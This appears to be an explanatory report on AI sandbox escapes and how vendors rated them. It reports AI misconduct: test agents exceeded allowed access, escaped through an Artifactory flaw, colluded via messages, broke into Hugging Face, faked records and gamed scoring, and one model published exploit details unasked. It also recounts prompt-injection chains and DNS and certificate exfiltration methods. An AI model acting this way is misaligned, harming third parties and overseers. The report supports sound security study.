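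Bernard reported the vulnerability on April 18, 2025, and published on July 25, the day Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw. Eye Security got a public acknowledgment but no money, because only flaws rated important or critical qualified for an award.

A flaw with the same moderate rating could have earned money in the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft requires researchers to test with a personal account. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI Bounty Program* had announced awards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in that version because "even moderate vulnerabilities can have significant implications". For the workplace version, the bounty at Microsoft's 2026 hacking event again accepted only critical and important flaws.

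### From the container to a victim's mailbox

Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, got much further than Bernard in a sandbox with the same basic design. Copilot refused to run commands that looked like snooping, such as listing the running programs, so Lahav disguised the code as a harmless speed test.

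Lahav then found a new way to become root. The container's startup script ran as root, but the ordinary account could edit it. Lahav added commands to the end of the script and got the container to run them. In 2025, Bernard had read a startup script with the same name in the same folder, but had used a flaw in a second script that it launched. Neither write-up shows whether the ordinary account could already edit the startup script at that time.

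At this point Lahav had little more than Bernard had. Rubrik Zero Labs concedes that root in a disposable sandbox with no network access "isn't impactful on its own". But root access let Lahav watch the container's network traffic, which showed that Copilot's sandbox ran on Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions. Microsoft rents out this service to anyone who needs to run untrusted code, so Lahav could rent an identical sandbox and experiment without persuading a chatbot to run the code.

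Lahav next investigated an unidentified service that was reachable from the container. It returned "not found" for every request Lahav tried by hand. Other Azure container products could reach the same service, so Lahav sent it a huge number of automated requests from an ordinary rented container. One type of request made the service save a small configuration file. The service didn't check who had sent the request or properly check the file's name, so Lahav could make it write to folders it should never have touched.

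Lahav assumed that these folders were in a neighboring container, also cut off from the network, and put the work aside for about a month. By then Lahav had gained root and found a flaw in an internal Azure service but had, in Lahav's words, "absolutely zero real-world impact".

The service's error messages showed whether a given file already existed. Lahav used them to look for files that would identify the machine, and found some that a cloud virtual machine creates when it first starts and that an application container doesn't normally have. The service was therefore writing to the host. Lahav confirmed this by having it write a file to a folder that the host shared with the container, then opening the file from inside the container.

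Lahav controlled both where the service wrote and most of what it wrote, and used that control to make the host run a program as root. This is much better evidence of an escape than a screenshot of a root prompt.

Even on the host, Lahav couldn't reach other customers' containers. Azure's isolation between customers held, and no other customer was using that machine. But the host had internet access, which the container lacked, so an attacker could send out any document that the victim's Copilot passed to the sandbox.

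That would have exposed only the files in one session. Lahav later realized that the connection also worked in the other direction. Copilot reads the output of the programs it runs, so an attacker could put a new request in that output. Copilot would carry it out with the victim's access to email, files, calendar and chats, and send the answer back through the sandbox. The attacker could read the answer and make another request, until the conversation reached its maximum length.

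To start the attack, the victim had to give Copilot a Word document containing hidden instructions to run the attacker's code, not mention it, and treat the results as further instructions. The attack combined prompt injection with a sandbox escape and, unlike Bernard's experiment, had a separate victim. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when Lahav recorded the final demonstration, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker. Rubrik Zero Labs says everything else in the recording is real.

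### Microsoft's response and the 8.8 score

Lahav reported both the route to root and the host flaw on February 10, 2026. Microsoft fixed the first on March 19 and the second in mid-April, and paid $48,000. It disclosed the host flaw on June 9 in *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which credits Lahav. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8, or "high", but Microsoft rated it "critical" on its own severity scale. Microsoft knew of no attacks using it and considered them unlikely.

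The advisory concerns Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs containers for Microsoft's customers. It describes an attacker who can run an untrusted container there with access to the host's network. Customers had to install an update themselves. The word "Copilot" doesn't appear in the advisory, so anyone who searched the CVE catalog for a Copilot escape could easily miss the entry.

The score also covers only the host flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw as requiring no action by the victim, which is correct for a customer's hostile container but not for the Copilot attack, where someone had to hand over the document. The score doesn't measure the damage from reading a person's mailbox either.

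Microsoft's severity score reflects the crossing from container to host. Microsoft used CVSS 3.1, which gives a higher score if an attack affects something outside the vulnerable component's security authority. With every other rating unchanged, the formula gives 7.8 for a flaw whose effects stay within that authority and 8.8 for one whose effects extend beyond it.

| | Bernard, 2025 | Rubrik Zero Labs, 2026 |
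|---|---|---|
| What the researcher controlled | The container | The container, then the host |
| Whose data was exposed | Nobody else's | The victim's documents, email, calendar and chats, but not other customers' data |
| What an attacker needed | Access to Copilot's sandbox | A victim who gave Copilot a document with hidden instructions |
| Rating | Moderate | Critical on Microsoft's scale; CVSS 8.8 for the host flaw |
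| Outcome | Fixed after 98 days; no bounty | Host flaw fixed after about nine weeks; $48,000 |

### Custom GPTs that shared a container

An attacker can sometimes reach someone else's data without controlling the host. Some sandboxes leak it over the network, and in others the victim's files are in the same container as the attacker's code.

OpenAI gave each ChatGPT user a single sandbox. This exposed files only to their owner until OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. A GPT written by a stranger could then use the same sandbox as the user's private chats.

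Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes a simple test by Johann Rehberger, who later found the Claude Files API flaw. A user uploads a file in an ordinary chat, then opens someone else's custom GPT and asks it to list the files in the sandbox. Rehberger's list included the file from the first chat. The creator of a malicious GPT could therefore steal or overwrite files the user had never shared with that GPT, such as a spreadsheet of their finances.

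Once a private GPT used the code interpreter, ChatGPT copied that GPT's reference documents into the shared container, where the user's other GPTs could read them.

Rehberger didn't need root, and no code left the container. The attack required the victim to open the malicious GPT before OpenAI cleared the idle sandbox, but users couldn't clear it themselves or tell exactly when OpenAI would. According to Rehberger, OpenAI confirmed the security problem after the report in early November 2023 but then stopped answering questions about its status. Rehberger published after more than 90 days, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024.

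A rule that counted only escapes to the host would have dismissed this report, even though it exposed private data and Bernard's did not.

### Coding agents and the programs that trust their files

The sandbox for a coding agent on a programmer's own computer usually lets the agent change files in the current project and protects the rest of the machine. But other programs read the project's files, and some run commands from them. The agent can therefore stay inside its sandbox and write a file containing commands that one of these programs later runs outside it.

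*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, reports seven such findings in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. An attacker could start these attacks with prompt injection, for example through a project's introductory file.

In one Cursor finding, the agent replaced a project's Python interpreter. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then started the replacement while checking which versions of Python were available. Codex let the agent run a certain Git command without approval because the command normally only displays information, but with the right arguments it could do more. OX Security had found the same kind of gap in Flowise's list of permitted commands.

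The finding that affected the most products involved Docker Desktop, a popular program for running containers on a personal computer. Docker Desktop has a background service with broad access to the user's files. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, found that an agent on a Mac could use this service to start a new container that could read and change the user's whole home folder, but only if the agent had network access. Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three companies and got three different answers.

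| Product | What the agent used | Vendor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Docker Desktop | High severity; fixed |
| Cursor | A project's Python program, Git data and automatic commands (three findings) | All fixed; one had a CVE number by July 2026 |
| Codex | Docker Desktop | Unintended, but informational; bounty paid, no CVE number |
| Codex | A Git command on the approved list | Fixed; high-severity bounty paid |
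| Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop | Not a bug, because the documentation describes the risk |
| Antigravity | Gaps in the Mac sandbox rules, and a task file for the code editor (two findings) | Valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit |

Short summaries omit these differences. Cohen and colleagues mark the Docker finding as fixed, which describes Cursor's response but not Google's. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had patched their products, but also that Google, one of only three vendors involved, did not patch its two Antigravity flaws.

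OpenAI said it rated the Docker report informational because Codex's current permission system blocks access to services like Docker's unless the user allows it, so most sessions were not at risk. That is a good reason to lower the severity rating but a weaker one for calling the report informational, because Lisichkin says OpenAI agreed that an agent could be led to write outside the project, which the sandbox is meant to prevent. Cursor's agent also needed a network setting, but Cursor still rated the flaw high and fixed it.

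Google argued that the Antigravity attack requires the user to first trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar replied, according to The Next Web, that programmers face exactly this risk every day. Pillar sells software that watches for such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its argument is the better one here. Programmers often open projects written by strangers, and one of the main reasons to sandbox a coding agent is to protect them from hostile text in those projects.

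Cohen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent able to write files other systems will trust "was never sandboxed in the first place". The sandboxes still stopped the agents from changing other files directly, and Cursor closed the gaps that the researchers found in its product.

### Is a flaw with no impact worth fixing?

Bernard's flaw did no damage on its own, and a company with many more dangerous bugs to fix might reasonably leave it for later. Microsoft says it always fixes important and critical flaws in its online services first.

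Under its rules for Windows, Microsoft asks whether a flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or feature, and whether it is severe enough for a security update. If either answer is no, Microsoft by default considers a fix only for a later version. Some protections, known as defense in depth, are extra layers in case another protection fails. Microsoft argues that bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs another vulnerability or a trick such as deceiving the user.

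These rules don't cover Copilot, but they suggest how Microsoft might think about root in a container. Microsoft doesn't count ordinary Windows Server containers as security boundaries, but it says that a program running under a non-administrator account inside one should not be able to gain administrator rights. By analogy, Bernard's flaw would have broken a rule, but how urgently Microsoft needed to fix it was still an open question.

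The case for fixing minor flaws is that attackers combine them. A Cloud Security Alliance article describes SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that linked three weaknesses, each of which made the next one usable. If the victim clicked one link, an attacker could take emails, security codes and files from their account. Microsoft gave the vulnerability, CVE-2026-42824, a maximum severity of critical. Engineers who assess each weakness separately may put off fixing all three.

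Root inside the container may have contributed less to Lahav's attack than it seems. In the summary of a conference talk, Lahav says this step served "to unlock a hidden attack surface", but according to the full write-up by Rubrik Zero Labs, the ordinary user account could already see the mysterious service. Root helped Lahav learn which Azure product Copilot used, and Lahav then found the host flaw from a rented container. If Microsoft had closed every route to root in Copilot's sandbox, the host flaw would have remained, and a researcher who had never used Copilot could have found it.

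The host service is a better example of chaining. Rubrik Zero Labs counts three problems in it: it required no authentication, let the sender choose the wrong folder, and let the sender add lines to the file. The container's access to the service was a separate problem. Blocking that access or requiring authentication would probably have stopped the attack, even with root inside the container.

Outer layers can also be patched late. On May 30, 2026, Rieder, a Microsoft employee, asked on a company forum why some Azure machines still lacked the fix for a known container escape more than three weeks after its release. The post, *Container Apps nodes running outdated kernel (6.6.130.1-3)* (Rieder, 2026), concerns Azure Container Apps, the product family behind Copilot's sandbox, but does not show that Copilot's own machines were affected. Bernard's finding that Microsoft had patched every known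 breakout therefore holds only for the time of the test. Removing routes to root inside the container might not have prevented this escape, though, because the flaw lets an ordinary account gain higher privileges.

A vendor can act on both arguments by giving such flaws a lower priority for repair and reassessing them if someone finds a way to use them. Microsoft seems to have done roughly this. It took 98 days to fix Bernard's route to root and 37 to fix Lahav's, which was reported together with a way onto the host.

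Microsoft could also have looked for related flaws when it repaired the first one, as CISA recommends. In both cases, root ran something that an ordinary account could change, so Microsoft would have needed to check the permissions on a small set of scripts and folders. If the startup script was already editable in 2025, that check would have found it with much less work than another investigation.

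## Who defines the boundary? One network gap, two vendor verdicts

A sandbox can keep code inside its container and still let data out over the network. Researchers found the same gap in two code interpreters, ChatGPT's and one sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Both blocked ordinary internet connections but still looked up domain names, and an attacker can hide data in a lookup. OpenAI fixed the gap before it became public. AWS deployed a fix, withdrew it, changed its documentation to allow the lookups, and finally closed the gap a month after the first researchers disclosed it publicly.

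### How a lookup carries data

Before a program can open example.com, it needs the numeric address of the machine that hosts the site. It gets this address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The program queries a resolver, a server that handles lookups for a whole network. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries the name server that the domain's owner chose.

Suppose Ana owns example.com and runs its name server, and Ben wants to send her the word "green" from a sandbox with no internet access:

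1. Ben's program looks up green.example.com.
2. The resolver, which is outside the sandbox, doesn't know that name and asks Ana's name server.
3. Ana finds the word "green" in her server's log.
4. Her server answers with the address 11.104.105.0. In the standard numbering of characters, 104 is "h" and 105 is "i", so Ben's program can read the answer as "hi".

The sandbox never connects to Ana's server, so a firewall that blocks such connections makes no difference. The site green.example.com doesn't have to exist either.

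The security company BeyondTrust (2026) used nearly the same format against the AWS sandbox. The first number in each answer showed whether more text would follow, and each of the other three stood for one character. Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded data, or 45 bytes, in the other direction. At that rate, a one-megabyte file takes about 22,000 lookups, but the 228-byte file of customer records in BeyondTrust's demonstration takes only six, and passwords and access keys are also small.

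The problem also occurs outside AI products. *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a private AWS network with no route to the internet. Programs in it could still look up example.com until a DNS firewall, which filters lookups by name, blocked the lookup.

### The AWS case

Companies rent AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter so their AI agents can run code. The customer chooses one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer controls. Sandbox mode needs almost no setup, and AWS originally said it provided "complete isolation with no external access". AWS's launch announcement, *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* (2025), also advertised "fully isolated environments", but noted that sandboxed code could exchange files with S3, Amazon's storage service.

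BeyondTrust tested the promised isolation by running a command in Sandbox mode to contact a server that recorded DNS lookups. The command seemed to fail, but the lookup reached the server. A tester who had watched only for web connections would have concluded that the isolation worked.

AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, with traffic in both directions and an interactive shell. BeyondTrust put instructions in a spreadsheet that an AI agent might receive for analysis. The agent then wrote code that repeatedly checked for new commands through DNS. In a test account, the researchers used this channel to list the files in S3 and copy customer records and access keys.

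Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the gap independently, as Hadad (2026) describes in *Cracks in the Bedrock*. The two reports overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap, with an initial severity score of 8.1 |
| September 4 | AWS reproduces it |
| October 22 | AWS reproduces the two-way channel and acknowledges its impact |
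| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the same gap |
| December 23 | AWS says it will change the documentation instead |
| December 30 | AWS gives the gap a severity score of 7.5 and the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| April 7 | Unit 42 publishes |
| April 15 | AWS closes the channel |

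AWS blamed the withdrawal on "other factors" and said it was working on a more robust solution. It later said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode allowed lookups "to support successful execution of S3 operations". A CVSS score of 7.5, which counts as high severity, doesn't strictly contradict that statement, because CVSS measures what an attacker could do, whatever the vendor intended. But customers could fairly ask why a problem of that severity needed only new wording in a manual.

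The reason AWS gave justifies some lookups, but not lookups of any name on the internet. A program has to look up S3's address before it can connect to S3, but it doesn't have to look up Ana's. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the repaired Sandbox mode on April 26. The names of AWS services still resolved and the code could still connect to S3, but lookups of google.com and github.com failed. AWS could therefore close the channel and keep the storage feature.

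AWS had meanwhile recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted "complete network isolation". Gebala tested that mode in a private network with no route to the internet, and google.com still resolved. The lookup failed only after Gebala added a DNS firewall. AWS did tell customers they could add one, but a customer who switched modes and did nothing else would still have had the gap. After April 15, that customer would have been worse off than one who had stayed in Sandbox mode.

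### How much depended on the isolation

An attacker first had to get code into the sandbox, which is not hard when the product runs code written by an AI model. The damage then depended on what the sandbox could read. The default permissions in AWS's starter toolkit covered every S3 storage folder and stored secret in the customer's account. BeyondTrust considers this far too broad for a code interpreter. According to Unit 42, customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful permissions because they trusted the isolation.

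Unit 42 also found that code in the sandbox could obtain the credentials behind those permissions. It did not call this a vulnerability in itself, since customers use the interpreter to run arbitrary code and the credentials were not supposed to leave the sandbox. But an attacker with a DNS channel could send them out and use them elsewhere.

AWS gave a better "expected behavior" answer to another Unit 42 finding, a web address that let code in the sandbox write to storage belonging to AWS. AWS replied that its own software used this address for logs. Unlike the DNS channel, the address allowed uploads to only one location, so an attacker could do little with it.

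Neither team reported a real theft. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* is a page of news reports with machine-written labels. Some entries are labeled "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, and others "hazard", which fits the evidence better.

### The same channel in ChatGPT

Check Point Research found that ChatGPT's code interpreter also blocked direct connections but allowed lookups. The attack began with a malicious prompt, which the victim might copy from a web page that promised better answers or free access to paid features. An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom GPT, so the victim only had to open it.

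In one demonstration, a custom GPT acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms, and got a medical assessment. The attacker's server received the name and the assessment. When asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The assessment is also better suited to a slow channel than the whole document, because it is shorter and contains the most valuable information.

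ChatGPT normally shows users what a custom GPT is about to send to an outside service and asks for approval. The DNS channel bypassed that step. Check Point also used the channel to run commands in the sandbox, and the results went to the attacker without appearing in the chat.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point published its findings on March 30 but didn't say when it had reported the problem to OpenAI or when OpenAI had discovered it, so the public can't tell how long OpenAI knew about the gap before closing it.

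### Why the two vendors decided differently

The vendors' written promises don't explain their verdicts. AWS had promised no external access but did not treat the gap as a flaw. By Check Point's account, OpenAI had said only that its sandbox could not make *direct* outbound requests. That statement remained literally true during the attack, because the resolver contacted the attacker's server on the sandbox's behalf. OpenAI could have defended the lookups as documented behavior more easily than AWS could, yet it fixed the gap.

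The difficulty of the repair explains more. AWS tried a fix on November 1 and had withdrawn it by November 17, which suggests it caused trouble for customers or AWS's own systems. AWS also had to preserve access to S3, which BeyondTrust says was a key customer requirement. ChatGPT's sandbox may have had no comparable need. Difficulty can explain a delay, or a judgment that other work was more urgent, but it can't fully explain the December decision, since AWS found a workable repair less than four months later.

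The victims differed too. AWS's direct customers are businesses, which can choose another network mode, add a DNS firewall and reduce the sandbox's permissions. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a blood test can't do any of this. A vendor might reasonably leave more of the work of securing a sandbox to customers who have the tools for it. This explanation fits both decisions, but the dates neither confirm it nor rule it out. The stolen records could also belong to the business's own customers, who can't choose a network mode either, and that weakens the explanation.

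The timing suggests that publicity helped close the gap in the AWS case, but doesn't prove it. The gap stayed open for 113 days after AWS decided not to fix it, then closed 30 days after BeyondTrust published and eight days after Unit 42 did. AWS had promised a more robust solution in November and may never have stopped working on one. In its January reply to Unit 42, it also committed to internal repairs, although the ones Unit 42 lists concern the credentials, not DNS.

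Gebala argues that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode before Unit 42 published. If so, Unit 42's article can't have prompted the fix, though BeyondTrust's still could have. But a test on April 26 can't show what the sandbox allowed on April 7, and BeyondTrust dates the fix to April 15.

OpenAI finished its fix 38 days before Check Point published, so publicity can't have prompted it in the same way. OpenAI might have acted because it expected an article, but it says it already knew about the problem.

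So the dates rule out the claim that S3 access made the gap unavoidable. They are consistent with AWS finding the repair costly and giving it higher priority once the gap was public, but they can't show how AWS weighed cost against publicity.

### A certificate as a way out of Vercel's sandbox

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also rents out sandboxes for code written by AI agents. In August 2026 it took almost the opposite position to the one AWS had taken in December. Tuttle (2026) wrote for Vercel, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, that a forgotten DNS resolver could defeat a sandbox even if the virtual machine worked perfectly, and that it hardly mattered whether people called the result an escape or a bypass.

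Vercel's firewall can block all traffic, including DNS lookups, or allow only the domains on a customer's list and filter lookups by the same list. If a customer allows only IP address ranges, however, code can look up any domain name. *Sandbox firewall*, Vercel's documentation, warns that code can use those lookups to send data out. AWS had the same gap, but Vercel's customers can read about it before they rely on the setting and can choose a setting without it.

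On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published a way out of the sandbox that this documentation didn't cover. It uses digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity to each other. A certificate can contain web addresses for the recipient to consult while checking it. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. The approved server then sent a request, carrying the data, to a server the attacker controlled.

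The sandbox contacted only an approved address, as in the attack through Claude's Files API. The approved server then passed the data on, and Vercel's firewall can't control where that server connects. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, called this "a very hard leak to patch".

Vercel made two promises, and AIR's attack broke only the second. Vercel said in an earlier announcement that a customer lists the domains the sandbox can reach and "Everything else is denied by default." The sandbox enforced that rule. But Vercel also says in its firewall documentation that customers can let untrusted code handle user data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated", and AIR's attack showed that the risk remained. Customers buy a firewall mainly to prevent exfiltration, so AIR had good grounds to call this a vulnerability.

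According to AIR, Vercel did not dispute the finding but said it needed time because it didn't yet know how to build a fix. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Asking for time is a third kind of answer, alongside fixing the flaw quickly and saying the behavior was intended. It is reasonable when a flaw is difficult to fix, as long as customers learn about the risk while they wait.

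Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that the AWS case was less about a bug than about the weakness of perimeter controls around AI agents. The AWS case supports this only partly, because a better perimeter closed the channel. The Vercel attack is stronger evidence, because a filter that checks destinations can't stop an approved server from forwarding data.

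### Documentation, expectations or law?

Documentation is the most practical place to set the boundary because researchers can read it before they start and customers can use it to compare products. AWS's revised documentation is clearer than the original. The developer guide describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services". AWS also offers an automated check for private networking, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails any interpreter in Sandbox or Public mode.

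But BeyondTrust tested the sandbox under the old wording, so its report described behavior that contradicted what AWS had said. AWS thanked the researcher for prompting it to provide "additional clarity", yet replacing "no external access" with "limited external network access" changes the meaning.

An alternative is to ask what a reasonable customer would expect. The CVE Program's rules allow for this by counting violations of an implicit policy. In AWS re:Post's *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment*, a customer asked what "sandboxed" meant for an earlier AWS product and whether an agent could leak data from an attached file. The accepted answer was that the code had no internet access. Most people would take that to mean the data could not leak, but the later cases show that code without internet access can still leak data.

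The word "sandbox" is too vague to define a security boundary by itself. Vercel's sandboxes and OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents allow internet access by default, so nobody could infer from the name alone that such a product blocks DNS. AWS gave customers more information. Its menu offered Sandbox mode and Public mode, and the description beside Sandbox mode said it had no external network access. Customers could reasonably conclude that data would stay inside. Vendors should therefore read their own promises as an ordinary customer would.

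The law could also limit a vendor's power to decide what counts as a vulnerability. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices, defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition doesn't depend on what the vendor intended. Manufacturers must also assess security risks based on both the product's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use. A vendor can narrow the intended purpose by rewriting its instructions and advertising, which largely determine it. It has less control over foreseeable use, which includes what people are likely to do regardless of the instructions. Someone who buys a sandbox for untrusted code will foreseeably run hostile code in it and expect it to protect their data.

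Most of the Act's requirements, including the risk assessment, apply only from December 11, 2027, but under its timetable the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

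These duties require reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger them. AWS and OpenAI had closed their gaps before the duties began. AIR told Smalley that it had found no sign of attacks through the Vercel flaw but couldn't rule them out.

The Act covers cloud processing only when a product's manufacturer is responsible for it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The code execution that OpenAI's servers provide for ChatGPT's phone app could plausibly qualify. A standalone cloud service that AWS rents to developers probably would not, so an AgentCore customer in Europe would still depend mainly on AWS's contract and documentation.

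## When the model itself leaves its test environment

In the cases covered so far, a person was trying to get past a sandbox, either to attack someone or to show that an attacker could. Since 2024 there have also been incidents with no human attacker, in which a model being tested for hacking skills reached systems outside the test. News reports called most of these incidents "escapes", whether the cause was a software flaw, a badly configured test, or a tester who had asked the model to get out.

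Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they often switch off safeguards that protect the public version. Many tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

### Two escapes retold without their instructions

The story that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its container comes from a short passage in the system card OpenAI published in September 2024. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The model tested was a version of o1-preview without the released version's safety training, and its task was to exploit a program in another container and get the flag.

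That container had failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test system, so the model couldn't do the exercise as designed. It scanned the network to find out why it couldn't connect, and found that OpenAI had mistakenly left the host's container management service reachable. The model used the service to find the broken container and tried to diagnose the fault. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag.

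Nobody had asked the model to use the host's management service, but the card doesn't mention a rule against it. In a commercial code interpreter, control over the host's containers would be a serious finding. But OpenAI says its test system didn't rely on the container or the virtual machine for security, so the boundary the model crossed wasn't a security boundary.

OpenAI called the behavior "benign" and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had "gathered more resources" when its goal proved impossible. Retellings tend to include only the dramatic parts. ZME Science, for example, called the model's solution "unprecedented" and attributed it simply to o1. In its December 2024 system card for the finished o1, OpenAI reported that it had not seen this kind of shortcut again on its cybersecurity tasks.

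A similar story about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. According to a version on the Chinese portal NetEase, the model got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park, and "no one told it to do this."

According to Anthropic's system card, a simulated user instructed an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a few approved services. The model developed a multi-step exploit, got broad internet access and emailed the researcher. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model, and the model didn't reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal services.

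The model posted details of the exploit on several public websites without being asked. The sites were hard to find, but anyone who found them could have read how to get past Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic called this "concerning", and it is the worrying part of the incident.

The correction has limits, because the same card reports similar behavior that nobody requested. During training, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that would let it skip the work. Attempts appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as the requested escape. Anthropic had sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, so even the lower rate would mean a few dozen cases. In all of them, the model used the internet only for its assigned task.

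### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the attack to the police and didn't know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack when they were supposed to be taking a test.

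The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known vulnerability and has to turn that vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

The models got out through a software flaw, according to OpenAI's account. Some secondary reports also describe an unknown flaw, but others incorrectly describe an open network connection. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network. When an agent needed a software package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet and kept a copy. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory and used it to make their own connections.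 Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with eight CVEs.

The confusion is understandable because Artifactory was an intended connection to the outside, much like the DNS resolver in the AWS sandbox, although data could leave through the resolver without a bug. Some earlier OpenAI training runs were also allowed web access, and in May agents in those runs used other people's exposed Hugging Face keys. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says it has no evidence that this key use was connected to the July attack.

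The technical report also shows that OpenAI had warnings. In late June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable, and OpenAI then found the break-in, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet by another route.

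Over the next few days, agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. They combined these with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and ran commands on 41 of its live dataset-processing workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to one cluster. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected it with its own models.

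The incident also involved outside services other than Hugging Face. The agents ran code in a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Modal's own isolation had held. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

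### What the agents had been told

The fullest evidence on the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

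Each agent was told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. The agents were also supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By METR's account, those who joined recognized that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group.

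Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. These targets are included because it is hard to tell which vulnerabilities allow an attack. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. As with o1-preview, the exercise was broken before the agents looked for a way around it.

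METR found that the models had gone to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, although OpenAI first said they had gone for the solutions. The models had already figured out how to generate the correct flags, but expected the scoring system to read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. If that's right, the models could have submitted their flags and passed without accessing Hugging Face.

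OpenAI set the period under review and could remove nonpublic information from METR's report. There was too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the records contained commands or results that an agent had faked, so anyone who checks a claim against the record of what ran could be misled. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique.

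Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own security monitoring before it knew who was responsible, so the evidence that it happened doesn't depend on those records. Hugging Face had also already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among its agents' files. Two companies with different interests therefore confirmed the break-in from separate evidence.

### Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot

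OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organizations across six of the runs.

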